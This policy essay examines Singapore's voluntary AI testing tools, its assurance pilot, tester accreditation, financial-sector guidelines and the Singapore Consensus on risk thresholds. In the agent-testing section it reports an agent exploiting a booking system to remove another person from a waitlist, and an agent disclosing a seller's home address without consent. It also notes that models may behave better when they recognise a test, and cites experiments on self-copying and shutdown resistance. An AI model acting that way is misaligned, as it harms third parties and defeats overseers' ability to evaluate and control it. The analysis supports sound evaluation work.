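IMDA divides the work into three steps. A company first identifies the risks that matter for its product and decides what result would be good enough. For example, CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from bills and invoices, worried most about wrong figures. It was also concerned that someone might manipulate the software into reporting zero emissions, and that the software might expose a client's documents.

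The company then runs its tests, first on the whole application and then on individual parts. If a chatbot leaks data, the cause might be a weak filter or vague instructions to the model, and testing each part separately helps identify which. A fault can also go unnoticed when the final answer is correct. For example, a search tool might retrieve the wrong document, but the model might still answer correctly from its training.

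In the last step, the company compares its results with the threshold, examines individual failures and decides what to do next. IMDA warns that a product could be right 99 per cent of the time and still be unacceptable if the remaining errors are dangerous.

IMDA lets each organisation choose its own threshold but says it should do so before testing, partly to prevent "moving goalposts" once the results are in. Supporters of if-then commitments make nearly the same argument. An organisation may still raise or lower its threshold after testing if it has evidence for the change and documents it.

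IMDA tells companies to consider "hard-gates" for content linked to severe or irreversible harm. These are thresholds that a product must meet regardless of its overall score. A product should have no benchmark failures on illegal material, such as terrorist content, or on high-stakes subjects, such as self-harm. If it has any, the company should fix the problem and retest until there are none.

This rule is the closest any of Singapore's testing guides comes to an if-then commitment with a condition for delay. It specifies a result and a response, and a company that followed it would not launch until the product passed. But the rule is voluntary, and it applies to an application's output, so a company can meet it by adding a filter without changing the model or measuring what the model can do.

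Litmus, a service GovTech built to test government chatbots, uses both kinds of threshold. It has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass overall. But a single failure of a more serious kind, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

### A worked example: six leaks in 200 prompts

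The numbers in this example are invented. A bank wants to know whether people can trick its chatbot into revealing confidential information. Before testing, it decides that no more than 5 per cent of adversarial prompts may succeed. It tries 200 prompts, and six of them produce a leak, so the failure rate is 3 per cent.

A different set of 200 prompts would probably have given a slightly different result. IMDA recommends confidence intervals as one way to show this uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a common choice when the percentage is small. If *p* is the measured failure rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95 per cent confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

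(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. The measured rate is below the bank's limit, but the true rate could plausibly be above it.

The chatbot has passed on a simple comparison. A stricter bank could require the upper end of the interval to be below 5 per cent, which would allow at most three leaks in 200 prompts. It could also run more prompts to narrow the interval. Sixty leaks in 2,000 prompts is still a failure rate of 3 per cent, but the interval is then 2.3 to 3.8 per cent.

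The interval accounts only for chance. If the bank wrote 200 variations on ten tricks, it has tested only those ten, and a criminal may know another. A criminal can also keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 3 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether a 3 per cent success rate is acceptable therefore depends on who is likely to attack and what they could get.

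#### Who decides what happens next

The bank decides how to respond to the result. Under IMDA's guidance, it should examine each of the six leaks. If they exposed customers' account numbers, it should probably tighten its threshold, improve its filters and repeat the test. If they exposed an out-of-date staff telephone list, it might reasonably relax the threshold and record why. IMDA does not require the bank to report the result or postpone the launch, although the bank's other legal duties still apply.

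By contrast, a developer might publicly promise, as in the fictional example from Campos and colleagues, to reach a named level of security if its model scores 60 per cent on a set of hacking tasks. If the model then scores 61 per cent, the developer has to reach that level, or pause development if it can't. It might break the promise or argue that the test was faulty, but either would be visible to anyone who knew the score. The bank also set its limit in advance, but it did so privately and chose its response after seeing the result.

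The remedies differ too. The bank can improve its product by repairing a leak, but the developer usually cannot remove the hacking skill without also making the model worse at ordinary programming. The developer therefore has to restrict who can use the model and protect it from theft.

#### Very rare failures

Small samples are a bigger problem for hard-gates, where no failures are allowed. If the bank had tried 200 prompts without a leak, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. IMDA acknowledges that a product may pass and still produce forbidden content in unusual cases.

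IMDA also underestimates how many prompts it takes to find rare failures. In a footnote, it writes that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. If each prompt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, 10,000 prompts give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Reaching 99.99 per cent confidence would take about 92,000. The higher figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that sending more and more prompts is impractical and that companies also need red teaming.

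A benchmark of ordinary size would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. This matters much more for severe risks. A bank can tolerate a rare leak and compensate the customer, but a chatbot that gives usable weapons instructions at that rate could do enormous harm.

### The October 2026 kit for AI agents

IMDA announced the second starter kit on 14 October 2026, a week after Tan Kiat How answered questions in Parliament about the agent that hacked an Australian healthcare database. IMDA consulted Singapore AISI and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

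The kit has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026):

- identify the risks;
- design the tests;
- analyse the results and the logs, which record what the agent did;
- keep monitoring the agent after deployment, and test it again.

The logs are the main difference from the kit for applications. A tester can judge most of a chatbot's answer by reading it, but an agent can also change things while it carries out a task. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia whose user had asked it to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only the user's booking might have missed this.

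In Canada, Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the seller's home address while handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace, and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. The visit would have looked like progress towards a sale, so a tester needs to see what information the agent disclosed to arrange it.

Testers check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made. They also look for mistakes, unauthorised actions and breaches of the agent's permissions, and check whether the safeguards worked. For example, a company with a booking agent might build a copy of the booking system, fill every place in a class and ask the agent to get the user in. It could then read the log to see whether the agent joined the waiting list or interfered with it.

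Such a test works only if the copy contains something to exploit. The agent in Australia found a real weakness, and it would have passed a test on a copy of the company's system that lacked that weakness. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it. IMDA's advice to continue monitoring after deployment helps with both problems, although by then the agent can do real damage.

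This kit comes closer than Singapore's other tools to testing for the dangers covered by developers' safety frameworks, since an agent that breaks into a booking system can hack and ignores its limits. But the kit tests an agent doing a particular job for a company that wants it to stay within its limits. The tests would not show how much damage the model could do if someone told it to attack a hospital.

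### Tests for weapons, hacking and autonomy

The table below compares the tools on three kinds of danger that appear in most safety frameworks. "Autonomy" here means acting beyond human control.

| Tool | Weapons | Hacking | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify checklist and toolkit | No specific test | Security practices of the company | Human oversight practices of the company |
| 2023 catalogue | Listed, but outside the baseline | Listed, but outside the baseline | Listed, but outside the baseline |
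| Project Moonshot, current release | Can check for harmful content | Attacks on the application | No test named |
| Starter kit for applications | Whether the application produces weapons content | Attacks on the application | No test |
| Starter kit for agents | No test reported | Unauthorised actions by the agent | Whether the agent keeps within its permissions |

The application kit covers weapons. IMDA's definition of undesirable content includes material that facilitates crime, such as content about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A company could use this part of the kit to test whether its chatbot gives weapons advice when asked.

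The content test doesn't show whether the model could give good advice. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents passes, even if the underlying model would give correct instructions for making one to a user who got round the filter. If another chatbot answers with a recipe that could never work, it fails, although the recipe wouldn't help anyone make a nerve agent.

A dangerous-capability evaluation would rate the two chatbots in the opposite order. When the UK's AISI tested several models in 2024, it scored whether an answer was correct and whether the model completed a task, such as a coding challenge. In some cases it used another LLM as the grader and, where necessary, compared the LLM's grades with human ones. Moonshot can use the same kind of automated grader, but for harmful content the grader normally checks whether the application produced something unacceptable,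 not whether the information would work.

The difference is similar for hacking. The application kit includes CyberSecEval 4, a set of tests from Meta, but IMDA recommends only the part on prompt injection, which measures whether an attacker can take control of the application, not whether the application could attack anyone else. IMDA mentions no test for offensive hacking, for help with developing weapons or for autonomous replication in its description of Moonshot's current release.

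Content tests can still help assess severe risk. Moonshot could help estimate *b* in the earlier misuse formula, the share of attempts that a chatbot's safeguards block. However, a fixed list of prompts would probably make the safeguards look stronger than a determined attacker would find them. Singapore's tools provide no way to estimate *s*, the share of attempts that would succeed with the model's full help, and capability thresholds concern *s*.

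#### Whether Moonshot could include such tests

The software is only part of the difficulty. Users can add their own benchmarks to Moonshot, so a biologist could write questions about dangerous viruses, connect a model and score the answers. A hacking evaluation would take more work, because the model needs tools and a set of computers it can safely attack. But the British institute has released Inspect, the software it used for its own evaluations, as open source, so Singapore's testers could use that instead of building their own.

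Writing the questions is harder, and publishing them can be unwise. The DeepMind paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* discusses how work on these evaluations could itself cause harm. A detailed weapons test might show a reader which steps matter most, and once developers have trained on the published answers, a high score means less. An open-source toolkit is a poor place for such a test. A government institute could keep the questions secret and run the test itself. Singapore AISI takes part in joint tests with its foreign counterparts, separately from these tools.

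IMDA can also reply that its tools are for companies such as banks and airlines, which could do little with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. An airline that learned its chatbot's model was good at virology could switch to another model, but the first one would remain available to everyone else. This is a fair defence of the starter kits, but it does not support MDDI's case for letting tests mature first, because a capability threshold would need different tests.

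The 2023 catalogue could have led to work on those tests. The foundation wrote that the catalogue would need constant updating, but in January 2026 IMDA still listed the 2023 edition among its resources. Several of the gaps the foundation found in 2023 have since narrowed, mainly because developers and foreign institutes built the missing evaluations.

IMDA mostly refers companies to the developer for the safety of the underlying model. It notes that most major developers test their models for safety, and says companies can use the results to judge how likely a problem is. It also suggests that an application should be at least as safe as the model underneath it, which gives the company a useful minimum but takes the model's own safety as given. When a company switches to a new model, IMDA advises it to repeat the same benchmarks, so the company would learn of a jump in hacking or biology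 skills only from the developer.

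## What Singapore's testing pilots, standards and accreditation have produced

A company that tests its own chatbot with Singapore's tools can ignore poor results and still launch. That would be harder if an outside firm had done the testing, customers expected to see the report, or a regulator could ask for it. Since 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have worked to promote outside testing and to get customers to expect test reports. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, has made some progress towards letting a regulator ask for them.

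### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the pilot in February 2025. They paired organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with specialist testing firms, which did most of their work in March and April. By May they had matched 17 deployers with 16 testers, according to the foundation. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* records that more than 100 people from ten industries took part. The organisers released their findings and 17 case studies on 29 May.

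The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains why the pilot tested applications instead of models. The foundation wants companies and public bodies to adopt generative AI widely, and it believes this requires more reliability than a general-purpose model provides. The reliability needed depends on context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk. A working product is also more complex than a model alone, because it connects the model to databases, business processes and older software, any of which can fail.

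The foundation called existing work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient". This matters for the dispute over thresholds because it means the pilot's organisers did not think application testing could replace model testing. They meant it to supplement model testing, which they left to others.

The pilot had five ground rules:

- the application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound;
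- it had to be live or about to go live;
- the work had to be technical testing, not a check on paperwork;
- the testers had to test the application, not just the model underneath;
- the testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it.

The last rule went further than anything in the starter kits, which a company can use on its own. But the rules did not include a minimum score or guidance on how a deployer should respond to a bad result. The foundation aimed to produce testing norms, a market for assurance and better testing tools, so a deployer could take part fully without changing anything.

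#### Why the tests needed experts

Most of the applications did several jobs. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 15 summarised text, 13 searched a set of documents before answering, 12 extracted data from unstructured material, 10 held conversations over several turns, and 8 classified items or made recommendations. The right answer for jobs like these often depends on the organisation's own records, so a public benchmark is unlikely to contain it.

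The main lesson was that risks depend on the industry, the use, the language and the organisation. TechNode Global reports that participants found it hard to turn general risks into specific tests, and that the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. The Straits Times adds that human experts proved essential at every stage of the pilot, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

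For example, if an application summarises a patient's record and includes 19 of the 20 important facts, software can count the missing one, but a doctor is needed to say whether it was a drug allergy.

This lesson complicates MDDI's argument that the government should wait for tests to mature. If a good test of a hospital product depends on doctors' judgement about that product, more research may never reduce the test to a score that Parliament could put into law. The research may instead produce a better procedure for reaching a judgement, which a law could still require. Anthropic ended up with roughly this kind of procedure for its weapons thresholds.

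### What the participants asked for, and the sandbox

At the end of the pilot, participants asked for more training, common standards, accreditation of testers, and cheaper and simpler testing technology. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* says the standards should ensure that two testers who examine the same system reach the same result. Participants added that the standards would ideally also be linked to policy or regulation "where it makes sense", for instance on whether an LLM may act as the judge. So some of those doing the testing wanted a closer connection to rules than the government has offered.

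The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD. Deployers and testers can now join whenever they are ready. The AI Verify Foundation explains that the sandbox also accepts AI agents, but it still does not test the underlying models. By May 2026 it had produced case studies in areas including recruitment, healthcare, education, legal services and finance, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

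AsiaOne reports that IMDA drew on the sandbox for the October 2026 guide to testing agents, so companies that never took part can learn from the few volunteers that did.

The sandbox's effect on the products is harder to judge. The AI Verify Foundation says the sandbox is meant to reduce testing-related barriers to adoption, contribute to eventual standards and support a viable assurance market. The sandbox meets the first aim when an application goes live. A safety regulator would also want to know how many applications the tests had stopped or delayed.

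### A standard for methods, still at an early stage

On 20 April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the agency that supports local businesses and represents the country in standards work, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, would publish it as ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The standard covers methods for benchmarking and red teaming and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

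The project's title, given in Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems*, suggests a narrower scope than "generative AI". A text-to-text system takes written input and produces written output, so image generators seem to fall outside the scope, as does much of what an agent does when it uses other software.

The standard is also at an earlier stage than the announcement might suggest. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives its full designation as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8. "AWI" means "approved work item": the committee has agreed to do the work but has not yet agreed on a text. "TS" means "technical specification", which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing or when they cannot yet reach full agreement on an international standard. Such projects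 usually take years.

Enterprise Singapore's announcement describes testing methods but mentions no pass marks. In a hypothetical example, two firms test a medical summariser on the same 200 patient records. The first counts only summaries with false statements as wrong, finds eight, and reports 96 per cent accuracy. The second also counts 24 summaries that omit something important, and reports 84 per cent. If both firms followed a common method, they would report about the same figure, but a hospital would still have to decide whether that figure was good enough.

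In February 2026, MDDI gave immature testing standards as a reason for not mandating safeguards. A finished specification would weaken that reason, even without a pass mark. Parliament could then require a minimum score and refer to the specification for how to measure it. This is probably the most plausible route from Singapore's testing programme to a binding threshold for ordinary chatbot faults.

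Singapore's testing work is much further from applying to severe risks, which need different tests. Only parts of a general method, such as how to choose a sample or check an automated judge against human experts, could carry over to a weapons or hacking evaluation.

### Accreditation of testing firms

Few companies that want an outside test of their AI products can tell a good tester from a bad one. Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026 to help them choose. The Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes it as a scheme for companies looking to hire outsiders to break their AI products before customers do.

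The AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. In the pilot, Yifan Jia of AIDX had asked for standards that would make results from different vendors comparable, and Miguel Fernandes of Resaro had suggested formally accrediting vendors and their methods.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out what the assessors look at:

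- whether the firm can perform the particular tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications;
- whether it has a relevant track record and is committed to doing business in Singapore;
- whether it is financially sustainable;
- whether it has the staff and systems to do the work;
- whether its stated business matches what it can actually do.

Firms pay no fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months, a short term that makes sense because the field changes so fast. After that, a firm must apply again and meet the standards in force at the time.

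The foundation says that accreditation covers a documented set of tests and risks and does not guarantee that a system is safe. Accreditation does not cover risks that emerge later, differences between deployments, problems that arise when a product connects to other companies' systems, or changes to a product after the test. The buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

The foundation also accredits testers, not products, so a client could ignore serious faults that an accredited firm reports in its chatbot. Clients pay the firms that test their products, so a tester known for strictness might lose business to a more lenient one. Auditors and credit-rating agencies have the same problem. Accreditation is renewed annually, so the foundation can drop a lenient firm if it learns of the leniency.

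Singapore has moved quickly on AI assurance. By comparison, the British technology ministry's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* starts with a consortium that will spend its first year on groundwork such as a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. But the technical criterion in Singapore's scheme refers to guidance on chatbots and similar products, so it gives little indication of whether any of the five firms could test a frontier model's ability to help with a weapon.

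### How buyers could give a test consequences

The government hopes that customers will reward companies that test. Economic theory gives this some support. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their products, and buyers know this, a seller who stays silent will look bad.

Suppose that products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes test results, buyers expect 50, so every seller above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers can then work out that the remaining products average 25, so sellers above 25 publish too. This continues, without any law requiring it, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing.

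The process stops early because testing costs money. If publishing a test costs the equivalent of *c* points of quality, a seller with quality *q* gains by publishing only if *q* − *c* is more than buyers expect from a seller who publishes nothing. When every seller below *q* publishes nothing, buyers expect *q*/2 from them. The cut-off is therefore where *q* − *c* = *q*/2, or *q* = 2*c*. At a cost of 15 points, every product below 30 goes untested, and halving the cost would lower the cut-off to 15.

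Singapore's measures fit this model rather well. A common method makes results comparable, accreditation gives buyers a reason to believe them, and the sandbox makes it easier to find a tester. Cost is an obstacle for smaller companies. In the pilot, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval said the cost and complexity of testing caused "too much headache" for those without deep expertise or large security budgets.

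The model also depends on buyers noticing when a test is missing, and a company new to AI may not know what to ask for. Public agencies could change this by requiring a report from an accredited tester in their contracts, probably without new legislation. The AI Verify Foundation's description of the accreditation scheme mentions introducing firms to potential customers, but no such requirement.

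The assumption that buyers will reward safety also fails for severe risks, because buyers pay for quality that benefits them. A bank will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't leak its customers' data, because a leak would hurt the bank. But it gains almost nothing if the model inside the chatbot is also useless to someone trying to make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay for that protection, however good the tests become.

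### What the financial regulator expects of banks

For most companies in Singapore, it is optional to use the sandbox, the services of accredited firms or the tests in the starter kits. A poor test result is most likely to have consequences in finance. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to every financial institution and every form of AI.

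*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Benicia Tan, 2026) reports that boards and senior managers should set a clear "risk appetite", the amount of AI risk the institution is willing to accept. Each institution may adapt its approach to its own risks, according to *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026). MAS therefore expects each institution to have a limit but lets it choose the level, much as the EU and California do with developers' thresholds.

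The draft that MAS published in November 2025 shows how this might work in practice. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* summarises the steps, which a bank might follow like this for an assistant that helps staff decide on loans:

1. The bank enters the assistant in an inventory of all its AI.
2. It rates the risk, considering at least the assistant's impact, its complexity and how far staff rely on it. It does this once as if there were no controls and again with them in place.
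3. It tests the assistant, with more testing for a higher rating.
4. Someone independent reviews it before it goes into use.
5. The bank monitors it, and controls any later changes.
6. It retires the assistant if the bank no longer needs it or if the risk exceeds what the bank will tolerate.

Together, these steps come closer to a safety framework than anything IMDA has published for deployers. They include a limit, an evaluation, a review and a condition for withdrawal, and a regulator can ask about all of them. The review is the weakest part as an outside check, because "independent" could mean another team at the same bank. Baker McKenzie's summary does not mention accredited testers.

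#### How much force the guidelines have

Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence and does not lead to a civil penalty, as Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains. But how well an institution follows them can affect how risky MAS considers it, and MAS can tell it to fix what it has neglected, so banks take the guidelines seriously. Peiying Chua Heikes of the law firm Linklaters, writing on Conventus Law, called the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but expected it to require major compliance work.

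MAS has also acted firmly on technology failures. In November 2023, it barred DBS, the country's largest bank, from making non-essential IT changes or acquiring new businesses for six months, after repeated outages in the bank's digital services had cut customers off from their accounts. MAS has less experience of acting on a worrying test result before anything goes wrong, and the guidelines do not oblige it to do so.

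MAS's expectations about oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those about controls over the AI life cycle apply from October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft guidelines included testing, review before deployment and retirement in the life-cycle controls. If MAS kept that arrangement, banks have two years before it expects them to meet the guidelines on testing and review before deployment. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether more guidance on agents is needed.

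The guidelines could affect model developers indirectly. Financial institutions are accountable for the AI in their services even when another company develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A large bank therefore has a reason to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for evidence about a model, and is more likely than an airline to get an answer. It would mostly ask about errors, bias and data security, because a model's ability to hack threatens a bank mainly when an attacker uses the model.

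Outside finance, test results might matter in negligence cases. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care can consider what careful companies in the same industry do. As external testing becomes normal, a company that skipped it or ignored a bad report would find it harder to defend itself. A voluntary test would then have legal consequences, but only after someone had been harmed and sued.

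### Willing volunteers, and rules that follow standards

Voluntary testing is likely to attract the companies that need it least. The pilot's 17 deployers had products they were ready to show to outsiders. A company that suspects its product is bad, or doesn't care whether it is, has little reason to volunteer, so the results can't be assumed to be typical of AI products in Singapore.

This criticism is only partly fair to the pilot, which was meant to find out how to test. Volunteers are good enough for that, and perhaps better than reluctant participants who were required to join. The criticism applies much more strongly to relying on the same programme to protect the public.

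The usual reply is that standards often come before rules. Companies work out what is feasible, a standards body writes it down, and a government later makes it compulsory. Teo's comparison with aviation implies something like this. In 2026, however, the official position presents cooperation with industry more as an alternative to regulation than as a first step towards it. EDB's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment* says the country is working with industry on frameworks and assurance tools "rather than taking a top-down regulatory approach".

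Finance is one example of the sequence. MAS published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI in 2018. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* (2026), banks, insurers and other firms later helped MAS write a handbook of practical methods, which it released in March 2026. The guidelines followed that October. The voluntary work led to firmer expectations, but this took eight years, and the guidelines still lack the force of law.

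Singapore has moved much faster with smart devices. In October 2020 its Cyber Security Agency launched a voluntary scheme that gives them a security label with one of four levels. Since April 2021, Wi-Fi routers have had to meet at least the lowest level to be sold in the country. The rule also covers imported routers, so Singapore could set a minimum without a large router industry of its own.

The lowest level was suited to being made mandatory quickly because it requires basic things, such as a way to update the software and no universal default password, that an inspector can check fairly easily. AI products have no equally simple check, but Parliament could start with a rule that sets no pass mark. It could require companies that deploy AI in a few high-stakes uses to obtain an outside test and show the report to a regulator. With only five accredited firms, it would have to keep the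 list of uses short at first.

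## What the Singapore Consensus says about thresholds

MDDI has given immature tests as a reason to delay binding rules, so the views of the people who study those tests matter. In April 2025 and again in May 2026, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees to agree on global priorities for AI safety research. The two resulting reports, both called the Singapore Consensus, endorse thresholds as a tool. Neither sets a threshold or commits its contributors to acting on one.

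### How the participants wrote the two editions

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft by a committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey chaired by Bengio, and on the research agendas of companies and institutes such as OpenAI and the UK's AISI. They sent the draft to everyone attending a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, whose participants came from 11 countries. After several rounds of written and in-person comments, they published the Consensus on 8 May.

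The aim of the Singapore Consensus was to record points of broad agreement. This favours statements that few participants would object to, so a numerical threshold would have had little chance of being included.

The first edition sorts research into three areas:

- risk assessment, which means working out how likely and how severe a harm is;
- development, which means specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it does it;
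- control, which means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves.

Casper and Mindermann led the writing of the July 2026 revision after the second meeting, which took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. The revision adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which a year earlier had taken up one paragraph in the area on control. The writers made it a separate area because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased and they concluded that prevention alone was not enough. Societal resilience includes preparing for AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, sharing incident reports, and tracking how people and companies use AI.

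The 14-member steering committee for the revision included an IMDA official and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, as did people from four of the five testing firms that the AI Verify Foundation accredited that October. China had not joined the Seoul ministerial statement on thresholds, so the Singapore meetings had broader participation in this respect. But the contributors spoke as individuals, and their views do not commit their employers or governments.

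### Thresholds in the two editions

The central statement on thresholds is the same in both editions: researchers assess risks partly to determine whether those risks cross "thresholds that demand specific action". Both editions also say that developers often define thresholds through key risk indicators, an idea from Campos and colleagues, whose fictional example used a score on hacking tasks. Siméon Campos contributed to the first edition and his co-author Henry Papadatos to the second, so the Consensus is not fully independent support for their approach, although many other people had a chance to object to it.

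The surrounding passages changed more:

| Subject | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What thresholds do | Act as "useful markers for further intervention" | Act as "early warnings or red lines" |
| Who might share them | "Actors", even with competitors | Companies and governments, even with competitors |
| Research still to do | Technical red lines or risk thresholds, as part of work on audits | Practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, including from biological and chemical weapons |
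| Measurement | A section on making tests precise and repeatable | No separate section |
| Loss of human control | Better ways to assess the risk | Better assessment and "clear, operationalizable red lines" |
| Priorities common to every area | No such list | A list that begins with "agreed risk thresholds" |

The move from "markers" to "red lines" is the largest change in meaning. A marker is a point at which people should look more closely, while a red line is a limit that a developer should not cross. But the 2026 wording allows a threshold to be either, so it leaves open how strict the response should be.

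The revision also adds a passage on AI that companies use internally before release. Casper and Mindermann want secure ways for outside authorities to learn when such use meets "thresholds triggering regulatory requirements". The EU could use such a method immediately, but Singapore would first need to set a threshold.

#### An example that events overtook

Both editions illustrate thresholds with the same example. If testers find that a system can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, people "may" consider this an unacceptable risk.

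Casper and Mindermann describe Anthropic's report that attackers used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. They add that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk from their models. On an ordinary reading of these statements, at least one model had reached the level in the example by July 2026. In response, they list research on better accounts of how attackers might use AI, harder hacking tests, and tools that help defenders find and repair weaknesses faster. They do not say whether the threshold in their example has been crossed or what should happen if it has.

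This is sensible as a research plan. It also shows that an illustrative threshold has little effect when nobody is responsible for declaring that a model has reached it.

#### What poor measurement implies

In the 2025 section on measurement, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that methods for measuring AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision, which is close to MDDI's complaint. They expected better measurement to reduce "the need for large safety margins" and to help identify capability thresholds more precisely.

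If better measurement reduces the need for large margins, that need is greater while measurement is poor. Engineers who are unsure how much weight a bridge can bear set a low limit and raise it if later tests justify it. The same reasoning would favour cautious provisional thresholds for AI, which MDDI has not proposed.

A margin wide enough to cover today's uncertainty could put almost every new model over the threshold. But waiting for better tests has drawbacks too, and Tegmark and colleagues did not recommend it.

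#### Open models and advance warning

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus expresses more concern than the first. Several developers had reported that they could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. Casper and Mindermann warn that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. They estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability.

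This gives thresholds a use that developers do not emphasise in their frameworks. If a closed model reaches a weapons threshold, and the lag holds, an open model may reach it within a year. A government could decide now how to use that year. It might require companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders, or speed up repairs to the software that runs its hospitals and power stations. Casper and Mindermann recommend research on both kinds of defence but do not tie either to a threshold.

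Such a plan would avoid the usual difficulty for Singapore, because the country can change its own hospitals, power stations and laboratories. Singapore would still depend on the developer, or another government, to say that the threshold had been reached.

### What rivals have a reason to share

Both editions highlight "areas of mutual interest", which are kinds of safety research and information that companies or countries can share without losing much to a competitor. The usual comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information and standards because a crash damages confidence in flying generally.

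Risk thresholds are the first example in both. With weapons, two rival laboratories lose almost nothing by agreeing on what counts as dangerous help with a pathogen, and both suffer if a third misses the danger. Other examples include shared reports of serious incidents and filters that remove weapons instructions from training data. Tegmark and colleagues note an exception. A company may want to warn others that a new system is dangerous, but the methods for drawing out its most dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

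A developer gives up much less by sharing a threshold than by obeying it. Casper and Mindermann say that agreeing on research and sharing much of the results often helps every party "at little to no competitive cost". A developer that delays a model to obey a threshold may lose customers, staff and its lead. Research topics chosen by mutual interest therefore include how to define a threshold, but tend to leave out the delay that should follow when a model crosses it.

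#### Why a shared definition is not enough

A simple game with invented numbers shows the difference. Two developers each have a model that has crossed an agreed threshold. If both wait until they have better safeguards, each gains 3. If both release, each gains 1. If only one releases, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing.

Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Releasing yields 5 instead of 3 if the other waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. Both therefore release, even though they agree on where the threshold is and would prefer that neither did.

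Now suppose a developer that releases is caught with probability *q* and then receives a penalty *p*. Its expected gain falls by *q* × *p*, so waiting is the better choice in every case once *q* × *p* is more than 2. With a penalty of 4, the probability of being caught must be above one half.

Research can raise *q*, the chance of detection. One of the priorities that the Singapore Consensus applies to every area is hardware that could let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets. For example, a chip might confirm who is running a computation and how large it is without exposing the model. But if the penalty *p* is zero, even certain detection changes nothing. The penalty has to come from a law, a treaty, a contract or angry customers, which a technical research agenda does not supply.

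### Red lines for losing control of AI

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. This could happen if systems actively resist control, or if people gradually hand over too many decisions. Tegmark and colleagues reported that some experts thought it implausible within several years, while others thought it likely.

By 2026 researchers had more to measure. Casper and Mindermann cite experiments on models that copy themselves to other computers, resist being shut down, or improve the software through which they act. They describe these experiments as only early evidence about separate abilities, and they judge that current systems still cannot cause a full loss of control.

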